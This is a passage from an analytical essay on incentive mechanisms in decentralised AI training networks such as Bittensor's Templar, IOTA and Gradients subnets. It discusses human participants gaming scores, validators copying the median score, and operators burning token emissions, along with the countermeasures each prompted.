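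Gauntlet responds to idleness with checks that take little compute. They test whether an update arrived, came on time and matched the current model. Each failure cuts the participant's score by a quarter, so three failures take it below half. If the score changed as slowly as it does in Cai and colleagues' system, this would take seven failures.

Lidin and colleagues warned that a participant could disrupt training with a single huge update before their score had time to fall. An attacker did something similar one Christmas Day by sending updates with very large values, and the developers spent 48 hours on repairs. Gauntlet now scales updates so that none can dominate by size, but an update of normal size can still point in a harmful direction.

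On Subnet 9, another training subnet, each participant trained a whole model, and only the best model earned the reward. Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025), who run the subnet, write in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* that this rule encouraged participants to hoard their models. Publishing an improvement would presumably have given rivals a better starting point.

In the replacement, participants each train a slice of one shared model and earn a fixed amount for each training step. Validators pick participants at random and repeat part of their work, without telling them when. They can do this because the data are public, whereas Su and colleagues needed encrypted pieces and several verifiers for the same kind of spot check. However, participants can't try out better methods, because the validator has to get the same result. Gauntlet lets participants experiment,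 but has to infer their effort from noisy results. Quinque and colleagues also designed a way to credit participants by Shapley value, but left it out of the first release.

TAO Daily's *From Exploits to Excellence* reports that participants in a third subnet, Gradients, now submit training code, which the operator runs on its own machines, and earn more the further they beat the others. As with Google's new system, the server does the work itself, so it no longer has to detect skipped work.

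Tests can leak even when the server runs them. Schilbe, an operator of a subnet for shopping assistants, describes an example in *How We Stop Miners From Abusing Our Incentive Mechanism*. Some participants submitted programs with stored answers that scored over 90 per cent, so the operators added a hidden set of problems. The subnet doesn't train models, but a federated-learning server that reuses its validation set could have the same problem.

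### Who checks the validators?

On Bittensor, a validator earns more the closer its scores are to the median of all validators' scores, weighted by *stake*, the tokens each has committed. Suppose three validators with equal stakes give a participant scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The median is 0.3. A validator that skips the evaluation and submits 0.3 matches the median exactly, unlike two of the three honest validators. Opentensor, the organisation behind the network, reported in *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024) that some validators were doing this and earning as much as honest ones, or more.

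Bittensor tries to prevent copying by keeping scores secret for a while, so that validators who copy others' scores see only old ones. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, updated in August 2026, acknowledges that this fails if the participants' ranking hardly changes, because the old scores are then still accurate. But reputation systems rely on stable quality, so track records are most useful when copying is most profitable.

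*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025), an independent analysis of 121,567 accounts on 64 subnets up to February 2025, suggests that pay followed performance only loosely. Among participants doing the work, the correlation between pay and stake was 0.50 to 0.80 on most subnets, while the correlation between pay and the performance score was only 0.10 to 0.30. This doesn't prove that higher stake caused higher pay, since participants who earned a lot may also have kept more tokens staked. The performance score was the validators' opinion, and on more than half of the subnets fewer than 1 per cent of accounts held a majority of the stake, so a few validators could have decided the scores. The data cover all kinds of subnet, not just training, and Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, which also develops decentralised AI.

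### When the server changes the terms

The theory of contracts assumes that the server keeps its promises. Bittensor has changed how it divides new tokens between subnets twice since early 2025. Gaspar, in *State of Bittensor*, explains that the share first depended on the votes of the largest validators, then on the price of each subnet's own token, and from November 2025 on how much TAO people moved into or out of the subnet. Under the last rule, a subnet loses income when its participants sell the tokens they earn. Its owner can prevent this by destroying the tokens instead of paying them out. On 16 April 2026, 67 of 128 subnets were destroying at least 99 per cent of participants' pay. (Gaspar owns a company that analyses these subnets and says it would benefit from interest in them.)

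Templar also destroyed participants' pay, but for a different reason. According to TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?*, it destroyed half during the 72-billion-parameter run. Afterwards, with no large model to train, it destroyed 95 per cent and gave the rest to the best performer in a contest.

In April 2026 Covenant AI, the company that ran Templar, left Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused the network's co-founder Jacob Steeves of suspending payments to its subnets, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). TAO fell 15 per cent within two hours. Steeves denied that he could suspend payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. Covenant also sold its own subnet tokens, whose prices immediately fell by up to 40 per cent, according to Gaspar.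 Participants who had kept their pay in those tokens lost money whether or not they had done good work, and recording payments on a blockchain did not protect them.

### Do participants know their own costs?

Contracts and auctions both assume that participants know what the work costs them. People who run racks of processors for Bittensor can add up their electricity and hardware bills, but they have difficulty predicting their income. According to Bittensor, Templar's top participants could earn up to 28 TAO a day, about $9,700 at the price in March 2026, but those who use only the standard code lose their place. Participants can't know in advance whether taking part will leave them better off, so individual rationality holds at best on average.

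Gboard keeps phone owners' electricity and data costs small, which leaves loss of privacy as the main drawback of taking part. Google never asks owners to put a price on that loss. They can only stay in or opt out, and an owner who has never looked at the setting counts as staying in.

Schemes that pay users for lost privacy must put a monetary value on it. In *Trading Data For Learning* (2020), the server compensates users for their loss of privacy, but the experimenters chose the highest value that any simulated user could place on privacy. Such a simulation can't show whether people would accept in practice the price they name in a survey, or whether they have a stable price at all. The paper also leaves the costs of computing and communication to future work.

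In the two-cost example, suppose a participant with a cost of 1 per unit believes its cost is 1.2. It expects to lose 1.42 on the 16-unit item, so it takes the small one and earns 1.78, the same as it would have earned on the large one. The server's profit from this participant falls from 14.22 to 7.11. The menu therefore gives participants no reason to find out their true costs. An auction does: in the example with five bidders, the participant with a cost of 1.2 misses out on a profit of 1.2 if it mistakes its cost for 1.6, because the participant with a cost of 1.5 wins in its place.
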